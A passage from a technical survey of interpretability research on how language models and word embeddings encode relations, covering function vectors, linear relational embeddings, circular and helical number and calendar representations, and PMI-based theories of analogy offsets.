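Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation and not on the format. They summed the outputs of the best three and called the result a concept vector. For the same relation, concept vectors had an average similarity of about 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the concept vector matched the right relation even when the model answered wrongly. But on prompts without examples, adding a concept vector gave the right answer only 14% of the time in the 8B model and 2% in the 70B model, compared with about 50% and 58% for function vectors.

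They found no such heads for "previous" and "next" when they compared items in familiar lists with symbols next to a marker in an arbitrary row. The 70B model got 98% of the list questions right, so it can evidently find the next item without a vector for "next" that covers both kinds of task. A nonlinear representation remains possible, since they searched only for linear ones.

A larger follow-up, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, covered seven relations, including plurals and past tenses, and added Qwen 2.5 models. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open and multiple-choice questions. One test used prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B preferred to translate. These are the tokens whose probabilities rose most when the researchers added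 a vector for opposites:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| Open questions in French | "su" (+31 points) | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

The token "su" probably begins "sucré", French for "sweet". So the function vector from French prompts carried both the relation and the language, while the concept vector produced the English opposite every time. The concept vector is closer to a pure relation vector, but it works only when the prompt already contains examples of the relation. The model appears to answer mainly by using function vectors.

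### A theory of adding the relation

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, prove that a small transformer can learn to answer by addition. They represent a relation such as *capital of* by a vector a, and what distinguishes one word pair from another by b or −b. Apart from noise and unrelated meanings, a query word x and its answer y are

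x = 0.1a ± b

y = a ± b

with the same sign in both. All these vectors have length 1, and those for different relations are perpendicular. Adding a to the query gives 1.1a ± b, whose cosine with the right answer is 0.999. But y − x is 0.9a for every pair, so the constant offset is an assumption of the theory. Bu and colleagues prove something else, namely that training can teach the model to extract a from a prompt and add it.

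The transformer has one layer. Attention combines the earlier tokens, a normalisation step scales the result to length 1, and the model adds it to the query's vector. When training uses question sentences, in which some word carries *a* but no word before the query carries *b*, the attention output comes to point roughly along *a*. The error can then become arbitrarily small, given enough dimensions and training data and little enough noise. When training uses lists of example pairs instead, the model also memorises the *b* vectors of the example words, and in a simulation its error stayed at about 0.2.

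Bu and colleagues limit their claims to factual questions with single-token answers. Even for these questions, their theory differs from what Merullo and colleagues saw in GPT-2 Medium. In the theory, attention supplies the relation, and the residual stream already holds the query word. In GPT-2 Medium, the country must first reach the last position, and a feedforward block then adds the update that turns it into the capital. The theory also gives each relation a single vector. Opiełka and colleagues consider this incomplete because function vectors change with the format, and they propose a separate vector for each combination of relation and format.

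## Which relations does a single offset fail to capture?

In Bu and colleagues' theory, each relation has one vector, which the model adds to the query word's vector. For some relations no such vector can exist, whatever the model has learned, and simple algebra is enough to identify these relations.

### Opposites, shared answers and cycles

Todd and colleagues' argument that opposites would need an offset of zero applies to every symmetric relation, meaning one that holds in both directions, such as "synonym of" or "married to". Allowing for errors doesn't rescue the offset. For a pair (a, b), let d = h(b) − h(a). Adding v misses by d − v in one direction and by −d − v in the other, and the mean squared length of these two errors is

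|d|² + |v|²

If a relation holds in both directions, as it does for antonyms, a single offset v has to fit both b − a and a − b. The total squared error is smallest when v = 0, so any nonzero offset does worse than none. A dataset can hide this problem by listing each pair in only one order. If it always puts the smaller thing first (small and big, short and tall), the average offset is a kind of size vector. That vector may do well on those questions but will fail on the reversed ones.

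The same problem came up in work on knowledge graphs, databases of facts in the form (subject, relation, object). TransE, a method from 2013, learns vectors for which subject + relation ≈ object. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) point out in *RotatE* that TransE has to represent every symmetric relation by a zero vector, which pushes the related entities together. *PairRE* (2020) adds that TransE has difficulty with "complex relations", such as those in which several subjects share an object.

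If adding an offset v to both Paris and Lyon gives exactly France, then Paris and Lyon must have the same vector. A test that looks only for the nearest word is easier to pass, because Paris + v and Lyon + v can be different points as long as France is the nearest country to both. But adding v doesn't change the distance between cities, so if cities in one country differ as much as cities in different countries, some will end up nearest to the wrong country. This may be why word arithmetic in Llama 2 7B failed to get from national parks to their states, and it fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 Medium's feedforward updates worked only for one-to-one relations.

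Cycles are a third case. After n steps of a cycle we are back at the start, so nv = 0 and again v = 0. To see what happens to the individual offsets, put the months on a circle of radius 1, with January at 0 degrees, February at 30 degrees and so on:

| Month | Position | Step to the next month |
|---|---|---|
| January | (1, 0) | (−0.13, 0.50) |
| April | (0, 1) | (−0.50, −0.13) |
| July | (−1, 0) | (0.13, −0.50) |
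| October | (0, −1) | (0.50, 0.13) |

If the months are evenly spaced on a circle centered at the origin, the step from January to February is exactly opposite to the step from July to August, and the twelve steps average to zero. But rotating any month's position by 30 degrees gives the position of the next month. This rotation multiplies the position by the matrix W with rows (0.87, −0.50) and (0.50, 0.87), so "next month" has the more general linear form h(b) ≈ W h(a) + c, with c = 0.

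Other matrices handle the other cases. For opposites, W can reverse the sign of the entries in which "big" and "small" differ. For cities and countries, it can set to zero whatever distinguishes Paris from Lyon. RotatE uses a rotation for every relation. It treats a vector as a list of points in separate planes and a relation as a list of angles. Symmetric relations use only 0 and 180 degrees, and following one relation by another adds their angles. But a rotation, like an offset, can't merge two points, so relations in which several subjects share an answer remain hard. If a relation gives one subject several answers, as from France to its cities, no function can produce them all as a single vector.

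### A matrix taken from the model

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such matrices in GPT-J. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the name, at some middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute o = F(s), where F is highly nonlinear. Near one particular subject s₀, however, a linear function approximates it:

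F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

The matrix W contains the derivatives of F at s₀, which measure how much each entry of o changes in response to a small change in each entry of s. A one-dimensional example shows the limits of this approximation. At s₀ = 3, the function F(s) = s² has slope 6, so its linear approximation is 9 + 6(s − 3). At s = 3.1 this gives 9.6, close to the true 9.61, but at s = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. One matrix can therefore approximate F well for all musicians only if F is close to linear over the range of their hidden states.

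Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and the constant b = F(s₀) − W s₀ over eight examples of a relation. The result is a linear relational embedding (LRE):

LRE(s) = βWs + b

The factor β, about 2 for GPT-J, makes up for slopes that come out too small, which they attribute to the model's normalisation steps.

They then applied the LRE to new subjects and measured its faithfulness, which is how often its most likely next token matched the model's. The test covered 47 relations and used only facts that GPT-J gets right. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. Comparing only the first token slightly inflates these scores. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) note in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* that it doesn't distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights".

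A constant offset did worse. As a baseline, Hernandez and colleagues added the average of o − s to each subject's hidden state, and this was less faithful than the LRE for facts, common sense, linguistic relations and biases alike. One reason is easy to see. If o = s + v for every subject, then

F(s₁) − F(s₂) = s₁ − s₂

so two trumpeters who lead to the same final state would need the same hidden state in the middle of the network. But the baseline is a harsh test of offsets. It starts at a middle layer and ends at the last one, so a single vector has to represent the relation and also convert between two layers that may encode words quite differently. A perfect country-to-capital offset within the middle layer could still fail it.

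The LRE also failed when Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the subject's starting vector from the embedding table. The early layers evidently have to add facts about Miles Davis to the hidden state first. In such cases W picks out an instrument already in the hidden state more than it turns a musician into an instrument.

For some relations, Hernandez and colleagues found no linear approximation that worked. GPT-J can name the chief executives of 69 companies in their dataset, but none of their methods exceeded 6% faithfulness on those companies at any layer. The relations with the lowest faithfulness were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible answers to encode linearly at one layer, though how often the training text mentions a pair also matters. Their failure to find a linear map from companies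 to chief executives in GPT-J is evidence against one, but doesn't prove that none exists.

To test whether the matrix describes something the model uses, they ran it backwards. To make GPT-J write "guitar" instead of "trumpet", they added

Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

to the subject's hidden state, where o′ is the final state for a guitarist and W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. Across relations, the success of these edits correlated with faithfulness at 0.84, and for nearly all relations the edits succeeded more often than the LRE predicted the right token.

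The LRE can also recover a fact that the model doesn't output. Nearly 12,000 prompts each stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. GPT-J almost always repeated the falsehood, and its most likely token was correct only 2% of the time. An LRE applied to the last mention of the subject gave the correct answer 54% of the time.

### One direction for each answer

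When many subjects share an answer, a model may have a direction for the answer even if it has none for the relation. Chanin and colleagues computed such directions by inverting an LRE. For "located in the country of", this gives a separate vector for each country. To make Llama 2 7B place Paris in Germany, they edited the hidden state at "Paris" in every layer, subtracting the France vector and adding the Germany vector. Across all the relations they tested, such edits made the new answer more likely than the old one 78% of the time, compared with 69% for directions from a standard linear classifier. The vectors also identified the correct answer for 81% of held-out subjects, compared with 73% for the classifier.

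Chanin and colleagues had to leave out one-to-one relations such as country to capital, because a direction for "has Paris as its capital" would apply only to France and couldn't be tested on any other subject. Their method therefore works best on relations where several subjects share an answer, which are the ones a constant offset captures worst. The difference between the France and Germany vectors is still a fixed vector that can be added to a word, but it represents a change of answer within the same relation.

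### Are word forms matrices instead of offsets?

Plurals and past tenses have so far been the best examples of constant offsets. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, seem to contradict this. They turned the BATS word pairs into prompts and computed an LRE for each relation in GPT-J, from one of the layers 3 to 9 to the last. They then tested the matrix and the constant separately:

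| Relations | Matrix and constant | Matrix only |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms (14 relations) | 95% | 90% |
| All others | 61% | 40% |

The LRE's constant hardly mattered for word forms. Adding a vector to the subject's hidden state without using the matrix failed to reproduce them, whether the vector was that constant or the average difference between final and middle states. Xia and Kalita conclude that the model encodes such relations by multiplication, not addition.

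That doesn't quite follow. Like Hernandez and colleagues' baseline, the additive methods have to get from a middle layer to the last layer without any conversion, so their failure says little about whether "cat" and "cats" differ by a constant within one layer. Nor does the success of the matrix alone rule out an offset, because a matrix can imitate one. Suppose that all singular nouns have something in common, so that n · s = 1 for some vector n. The matrix that turns s into

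s + (n · s)v

then adds the same v to every noun, with no constant term. Whether GPT-J's derivatives work this way is unknown, but the experiment can't distinguish this from a plural that really depends on the noun. It is therefore compatible with Reif and colleagues' plural vector in Llama 3's embedding table.

The first-token rule also makes some word forms easy to get right. If the tokenizer splits "walkable" after "walk", a method that returns the base word unchanged is scored as correct. Xia and Kalita partly address this by listing derived words for which the matrix ranked the correct form above the base word.

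Results were similar in Llama 7B, but the evidence for the matrix was weaker in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone was 56% faithful, compared with 68% for the full LRE. For the colours of things, the full LRE reached 70%, the matrix alone 19%, and the constant alone 45%. The constant is the same for every object, so it can't encode that a banana is yellow. Perhaps it raises the scores of colour words in general, and the hidden state determines which one scores highest. An average country-to-capital offset may work the same way for capitals.

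### Days and months on a circle

The circle of months in the table above was invented, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues found real circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and looked at the hidden states that each group reconstructs. In a few groups, the days of the week or the months of the year lay around a circle in calendar order.

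A two-dimensional feature may just be a combination of two simpler ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active at the same time, as separate features for dog breeds might be. A circle can't be split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, x² + y² = 1, so x determines y up to its sign, however the axes are turned. If the model uses the circle as a whole, that refutes the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

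Researchers tested whether language models use circular representations of days and months to do arithmetic, with prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then replaced the circular part of the hidden state at "Monday" with the point for another day and set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire hidden state. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, so having the circles is not enough for a model to do this arithmetic.

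If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, no constant offset can capture "next day". Lee and colleagues list the circle among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, which says that every feature is a direction, but it is still compatible with linear representation in a broader sense. Their own definition allows features with several components, so a circular feature counts as linearly represented whenever some W and c turn the hidden state into (cos θ, sin θ). Engels and colleagues found their circles with this kind of linear probe, and they describe them as linear in the sense that they lie in a plane.

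### Seven points or a continuous ring?

Engels and colleagues also noticed that Mistral 7B placed "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the ring represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

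The model also did not appear to use the ring to predict the time. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the hidden state at "Wednesday" halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step off the ring, in the direction that separates "early" from "late", changed it by one to two hours. When Gupta and colleagues moved the state around the ring at layer 2, the later layers responded little near each weekday and strongly in between. They conclude that the ring behaves like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

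The tests covered only the weekdays, which are discrete, so a circle of colours might behave differently. The result changes little for word relations, because stepping from Monday to Tuesday requires only the seven points that represent the days.

They also took web excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the other six. The preceding text moved all seven hidden states by roughly the same amount. In the plane of the ring, the states for one weekday had a spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, which fell to 0.23 once the researchers subtracted each excerpt's average. Hu and colleagues had found that context moves each word in its own way, but their words covered many subjects. For seven closely related words, subtracting one word's state from another's cancels most of the context's effect. The Monday-to-Tuesday offset is therefore fairly stable across texts, even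 though it differs from the Thursday-to-Friday offset.

### Numbers on a helix

Counting never returns to its starting point, so "next number" could in principle be a constant offset. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something more complicated in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the hidden state for a number a from 0 to 99 as a combination of a straight line and four circles:

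h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here C is a matrix fitted to the hidden states. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even. With only one circle, the shape would be an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase.

Adding 1 moves every number the same distance along the line, but it also turns each circle. On the circle with period 10, the step from 1 to 2 is opposite to the step from 6 to 7, so the whole offset can't be constant. The formula implies that adding 10 comes closer to a constant offset, since the three faster circles return to where they were and only the slowest turns, by 36 degrees. Adding any fixed amount rotates each circle and shifts the number along the line, which is again a map of the form W h(a) + c. The helix therefore rules out a constant offset for "next number", although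 a linear map fits it well, and its circles are further evidence against one-dimensional features.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it an addition problem with the wrong first number and replacing the hidden state at that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real hidden state and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. On other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5, the helix did worse than the nine directions in which the hidden states vary most, so it probably doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about numbers.

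Adding two numbers takes more than a linear map. The cosine of a sum is

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For a fixed y, cos(x + y) is linear in cos x and sin x, but when both numbers vary, the model has to multiply terms in x by terms in y. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices representing the two numbers to the last position, where feedforward blocks 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.

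### How Llama gets from August to February

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. With the months on a circle, the obvious method would be to rotate by 180 degrees.

Researchers searched the hidden state at the last position for the part that carries the result, separately for ordinary sums and for questions about months. When they copied this part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into a sum, the model wrote 14, or sometimes 114. The model also distinguished sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21. For some questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had the correct sum of 30 but failed to turn it into the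 correct month.

The model does the addition in the feedforward block of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons there, about 0.2% of the block, that work on months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The addition uses the periods of decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12 or 7. A circle of months appears at the last position only from about layer 22, after the model has computed the sum.

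This result doesn't contradict the interventions of Engels and colleagues. If the model reads the number 8 from August's place on the circle, moving August to another place will still change the answer. But even a correct matrix for a relation may not describe what the model does. For example, Llama apparently doesn't rotate the months by 30 degrees, even though that rotation fits them perfectly.

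### A code that uses size instead of direction

Circles and helices still give each feature its own line, plane or slightly larger subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code without these separate subspaces. They trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them, which requires storing the whole sequence in one vector before producing any output.

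Suppose that the tokens a, b and c have the vectors x_a, x_b and x_c, all of length 1. In simplified form, a small network stores the sequence b, a, c as

x_b + 0.1 x_a + 0.01 x_c

A token's vector has the same direction wherever the token occurs, and the vector's size gives the token's position. To read the sequence, the network finds the largest component, outputs its token, "b", subtracts that component, and goes on to "a". Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network can read each layer only after removing the one outside it.

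They tested it by trying to change one or more tokens in the stored sequence. If each position has its own subspace, swapping in the contents of that subspace from another sequence should work. If the network uses an onion, one should instead add the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. These are the success rates for networks of different sizes:

| Entries in the vector | Separate subspace for each position | Onion |
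|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The networks with 128 and 256 entries fit a third account better, in which subspaces encode pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the two smallest networks, only the onion account worked, and a linear probe could not read the sequence from their vectors. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to a lack of space. Thirty possible tokens in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions, which is a lot for 64 entries, whereas the onion account needs only thirty directions at different sizes.

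This is the clearest case here against linear representation, because no fixed linear readout recovers the token at a given position. Yet changing the second token from "a" to "c" still means adding a constant offset, 0.1(x_c − x_a), whatever the other tokens are. A constant offset can therefore change a feature that no fixed linear readout can recover. How much this matters for language models is uncertain. Csordás and colleagues found the onion as the only solution in tiny networks on an artificial task, and the larger networks switched to subspaces. They suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since transformers also have more features than dimensions, but they didn't test any.

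### Relations that exist only in the prompt

A fixed offset between two words cannot represent a relation that changes from one text to the next. After reading "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", a model can identify what Bob eats, although nothing in its vocabulary connects Bob with pears. In the next prompt, Bob may eat the apple instead.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, nevertheless found a constant vector involved in answering the question. For many lists, he compared the hidden states at the end of a question about the first fact and a question about the second, and averaged the differences. When he added this average, the "ordinal vector", to a question about the first fact in a new list, with new names and foods, the model often answered with the second fact instead. Across all twelve possible changes from one fact to another in lists of four, this worked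 84.1% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B, 53.9% in Gemma 3 4B and 36.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked.

The vector depends on the order of the facts, not the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In all three models, the hidden state for a question about her resembled the state for a second fact at least 96% of the time. The vector also depends little on which relation the sentences express. Zhou computed a vector only from sentences with "eats" and applied it to five other relations. After he adjusted its length, it worked almost as well as vectors made for those relations.

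So the ordinal vector indicates where the answer is in the text, and the model then has to retrieve it. The model does this only within a limited range of layers. In Gemma, the success rate fell from 44.3% at one layer to zero at the next, where the hidden state had begun to encode the answer itself.

The lists also show that a single offset can capture the step from the first fact to the second, but not the general relation "next fact". The offset from the first fact to the second is roughly constant across lists, and so is the offset from the second to the third, but the two point in different directions. Zhou found that in longer lists the steps become shorter towards the end.

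## Why does training on text produce offsets for some relations?

Word2vec and language models learn to predict words from other words, not to solve analogies, and the offsets appear as a by-product. Levy and Goldberg's count vectors also solve analogies, so an explanation can start from how often words occur near each other.

### From counts to offsets

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

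PMI(w, c) = log(p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))) = log(p(c|w) / p(c))

Here p(c|w) is the probability that a word picked at random from near w is c. Word2vec learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for the word as a neighbour of others, and most users throw the second away. In another paper from 2014, Levy and Goldberg proved that skip-gram's training error is lowest when the vector of w and the neighbour vector of c satisfy

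w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

where k is a training setting. If we write this equation for "queen" and for "king" and subtract, both log k and p(c) cancel:

(queen − king) · c = log(p(c|queen) / p(c|king))

The offset therefore records, for every neighbour c, how much more often c occurs near "queen" than near "king". These invented figures show occurrences per 1,000 nearby words:

| Neighbour c | man | woman | king | queen | log(woman/man) | log(queen/king) |
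|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 40 | 10 | 32 | 8 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| she | 10 | 40 | 8 | 32 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| throne | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| walked | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| bees | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 3.00 |

In the first four rows, the last two columns agree. If they agreed for every word in the vocabulary, the two offsets would have the same dot product with every neighbour vector. The offsets would then have to be equal, unless the neighbour vectors all lie in a smaller subspace. The columns disagree for "bees" because there are queen bees but no king bees, and real text has many such exceptions.

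PMI divides by p(w), so it doesn't matter here if "king" is much more common than "queen". GloVe uses the logarithms of raw counts, where a difference in frequency adds the same constant to every row. It also learns a separate number for each word, which can absorb this constant. If that number doesn't absorb all of the constant, the two offsets differ by a term for word frequency.

Pennington, Socher and Manning used these ratios to motivate GloVe in 2014, but their argument doesn't explain why the ratios should agree or why a few hundred entries per word are enough to preserve the pattern.

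### What the formal theories assume

Low-dimensional vectors fit PMI badly. In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) trained vectors so that their dot products would match PMI, and the average error was 17%. Solving an analogy combines six such dot products, and the best answer usually beats the runner-up by only a little, so errors of this size could easily make a wrong answer score highest.

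Arora and colleagues explain that the errors average out. They assume that a topic vector drifts slowly through a text, that each word appears with probability proportional to exp(topic · word), and that the word vectors point in all directions about equally. From these assumptions they prove that PMI(w, w′) is approximately w · w′/d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, even when d is small. Each row of the table is then an equation that the offset should satisfy. A vocabulary of n words gives n equations for only d unknown entries, so a few odd rows like "bees" barely change the best solution. They prove that the relative error shrinks by a factor of about √(d/n), which is about 0.07 for 300 entries and the 68,430 words of their Wikipedia vocabulary.

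The assumption about directions is the weak point. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments in which word2vec vectors were not spread evenly. They avoid the assumption but need others: the vectors must reproduce PMI exactly, each word's neighbour vector must be a fixed multiple of its ordinary vector, and every word must have the same probability of occurring near itself. The squared distance between two words then depends only on

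csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

and falls as csPMI rises. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so one can now state the condition for an exact analogy using counts alone. The csPMI of man and woman must equal that of king and queen, the csPMI of man and king must equal that of woman and queen, and the four words' rows of PMI values must lie in one plane. In real skip-gram vectors, csPMI and distance were only moderately related, with a correlation a little above 0.5 in size. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, also doubt that the four words lie in a plane, since real offsets are closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

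In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) derive an expression for the gap between "queen" and king − man + woman instead of assuming that it is zero. In their definition, {king, woman} paraphrases {queen, man} if the words found near both "king" and "woman" are distributed like those found near both "queen" and "man". The gap is a paraphrase error plus terms for how strongly the words within each set depend on each other. They assume that word vectors are close to a linear function of PMI, and that every small set of words occurs together at least sometimes.

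Fournier and Dunbar tested this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word sets needed for the BATS questions occurred together in a five-word window, yet word2vec vectors trained with the same window did about as well on BATS as expected. For the sets that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked 100 million possible word pairs by how well they paraphrased the set. The average rank of the pair from the analogy was between about 727,000th and 52 millionth, depending on the relation. Sparse counts may exaggerate these ranks, because the researchers had to replace the logarithm of zero with an arbitrary large value.

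A simpler reason to doubt that paraphrases cause the offsets is that word2vec learns only from pairs of words that occur together, whereas a paraphrase involves three words at once. In the sum of Allen and Hospedales' error terms, all the probabilities involving more than two words cancel. Their equation is correct, but it splits a quantity that depends only on pairs into parts that word2vec does not use in training.

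*Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* explains the weaker result, in which offsets share a direction but not a length. It shows that a training objective similar to word2vec's, which pulls words towards their neighbours and pushes them away from other words, is enough to produce such offsets. But this argument also relies on matching probability ratios, as does Arora and colleagues' account of analogies.

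### Words as combinations of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a reason for the ratios to match. In their model, a word is a list of d attributes, each either +1 or −1. One attribute might be female or male, and another royal or not royal. Each attribute independently affects which words occur together. In the simplest version, sharing a value on attribute k multiplies the chance that two words occur together by 1 + s_k, and differing on it multiplies the chance by 1 − s_k.

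Suppose that s is 0.6 for gender. Then "she" is 1.6/0.4 = 4 times as common near "queen" as near "king", which is the ratio in the table. It is also 4 times as common near "woman" as near "man", because royalty affects "king" and "queen" equally and cancels. Taking logarithms turns the product over attributes into a sum:

PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁a₁b₁ + γ₂a₂b₂ + … + γ_d a_d b_d

where a and b are the attribute values of the two words and γ_k is half of log((1 + s_k)/(1 − s_k)). Apart from the constant, a vector with one entry per attribute reproduces this sum exactly. Changing a word from male to female changes one entry by a fixed amount, so the gender offset is the same for every word.

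Korchinski and colleagues tested several of the model's predictions. Accuracy on analogies should rise as the vectors get longer, until they have room for every attribute. In vectors built from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, accuracy did rise with length and then level off. Taking the logarithm of the co-occurrence matrix should also improve accuracy. Without the logarithm, the matrix contains extra patterns for combinations such as "female and royal", and including these in the vectors makes the gender offset depend on whether a word is royal. On Wikipedia, vectors built from the logarithm were more accurate.

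Noise should do little harm. An attribute affects the PMI of every pair of words, so its total strength in the matrix grows in proportion to m, the number of words. Independent errors partly cancel, so their strength grows only with √m. With 10,000 words, the attributes gain a factor of 100 over the noise. This resembles Arora and colleagues' argument about averaging but doesn't require the word vectors to point equally in all directions. In very long vectors, however, the extra entries begin to reflect noise, and accuracy falls again.

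A real language has no word for most combinations of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues simulated this with twelve attributes, which allow 4,096 words, by keeping a random 15% of the words and adding noise. Dropping the other words removed more than 97% of the co-occurrence matrix, but analogies still worked very well when the word vectors had at least twelve entries.

The attribute model's last prediction is that analogies should still work when the two words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", never occur together. The gender of "queen" shows in how often it occurs with "she", "dress", "Elizabeth" and thousands of other words, so losing the entry for "king" and "queen" makes hardly any difference. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos had already found in 2020 that word2vec-style analogies still worked after they removed the sentences that contained both words of a pair. Korchinski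 and colleagues set the entries for such pairs to zero in the Wikipedia matrix, one relation at a time, and accuracy barely fell.

If the model is right, a relation should have a constant offset when it changes a single attribute and that attribute affects the surrounding words in much the same way for every word. Plurals nearly meet this condition, since almost any plural noun tends to appear near words like "many" and "are". Opposites don't, because "hot" and "cold" differ in temperature while "big" and "small" differ in size. Derived words are probably somewhere in between, since adding "-er" to "walk" gives a person but adding it to "toast" gives a machine.

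The model is very idealised. Korchinski and colleagues mention that it leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. Their Wikipedia tests also measure analogy accuracy, which can be high even when the offsets agree only loosely. In the ideal model, the offsets for a relation are identical, but word2vec's offsets had an average cosine of only about 0.3 even for inflection, so the shared attribute doesn't explain most of an individual offset.

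### When the same statistics give a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extend the reasoning from single attributes that can be switched to properties that vary continuously, such as the time of year, historical dates and places on a map. They found that the distance between two months largely determines how much more often than chance they occur together on Wikipedia, and that it hardly matters which months they are. They call this translation symmetry.

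The four seasons make a small example. Suppose that PMI is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Two entries per word are enough to reproduce all these values as dot products:

| Season | Vector | Offset to the next season |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Summer | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Autumn | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Winter | (0, −1) | (1, 1) |

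Fitting dot products to pointwise mutual information (PMI) gives a constant offset for gender but not for "next season". The vectors for the seasons lie on a circle, so the step from spring to summer is the reverse of the step from autumn to winter.

Karkada and colleagues prove that the vectors for the twelve months consist of waves. If x is a month's angle on the circle, the entries of its vector are proportional to cos x, sin x, cos 2x, sin 2x and so on. The slowest waves are the largest, so a plot of the two main directions shows a plain circle. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. A linear probe can still read off the year, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. These shapes appeared both in vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of a large language model.

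The months also form a circle without direct data on how often they occur with one another. Karkada and colleagues set the PMI of every pair of months to zero in a matrix for 25,000 words, then built vectors with 1,000 entries from it. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order, because words like "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often with some months than with others. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

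Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word vectors, not for language models, which can use context. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months' vectors became more circular from layer to layer, and co-occurrence counts don't explain how. But Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn which pairs of words occur together before they learn more complicated patterns, so later layers may build on a geometry that comes from simple counts.

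### What next-token training adds

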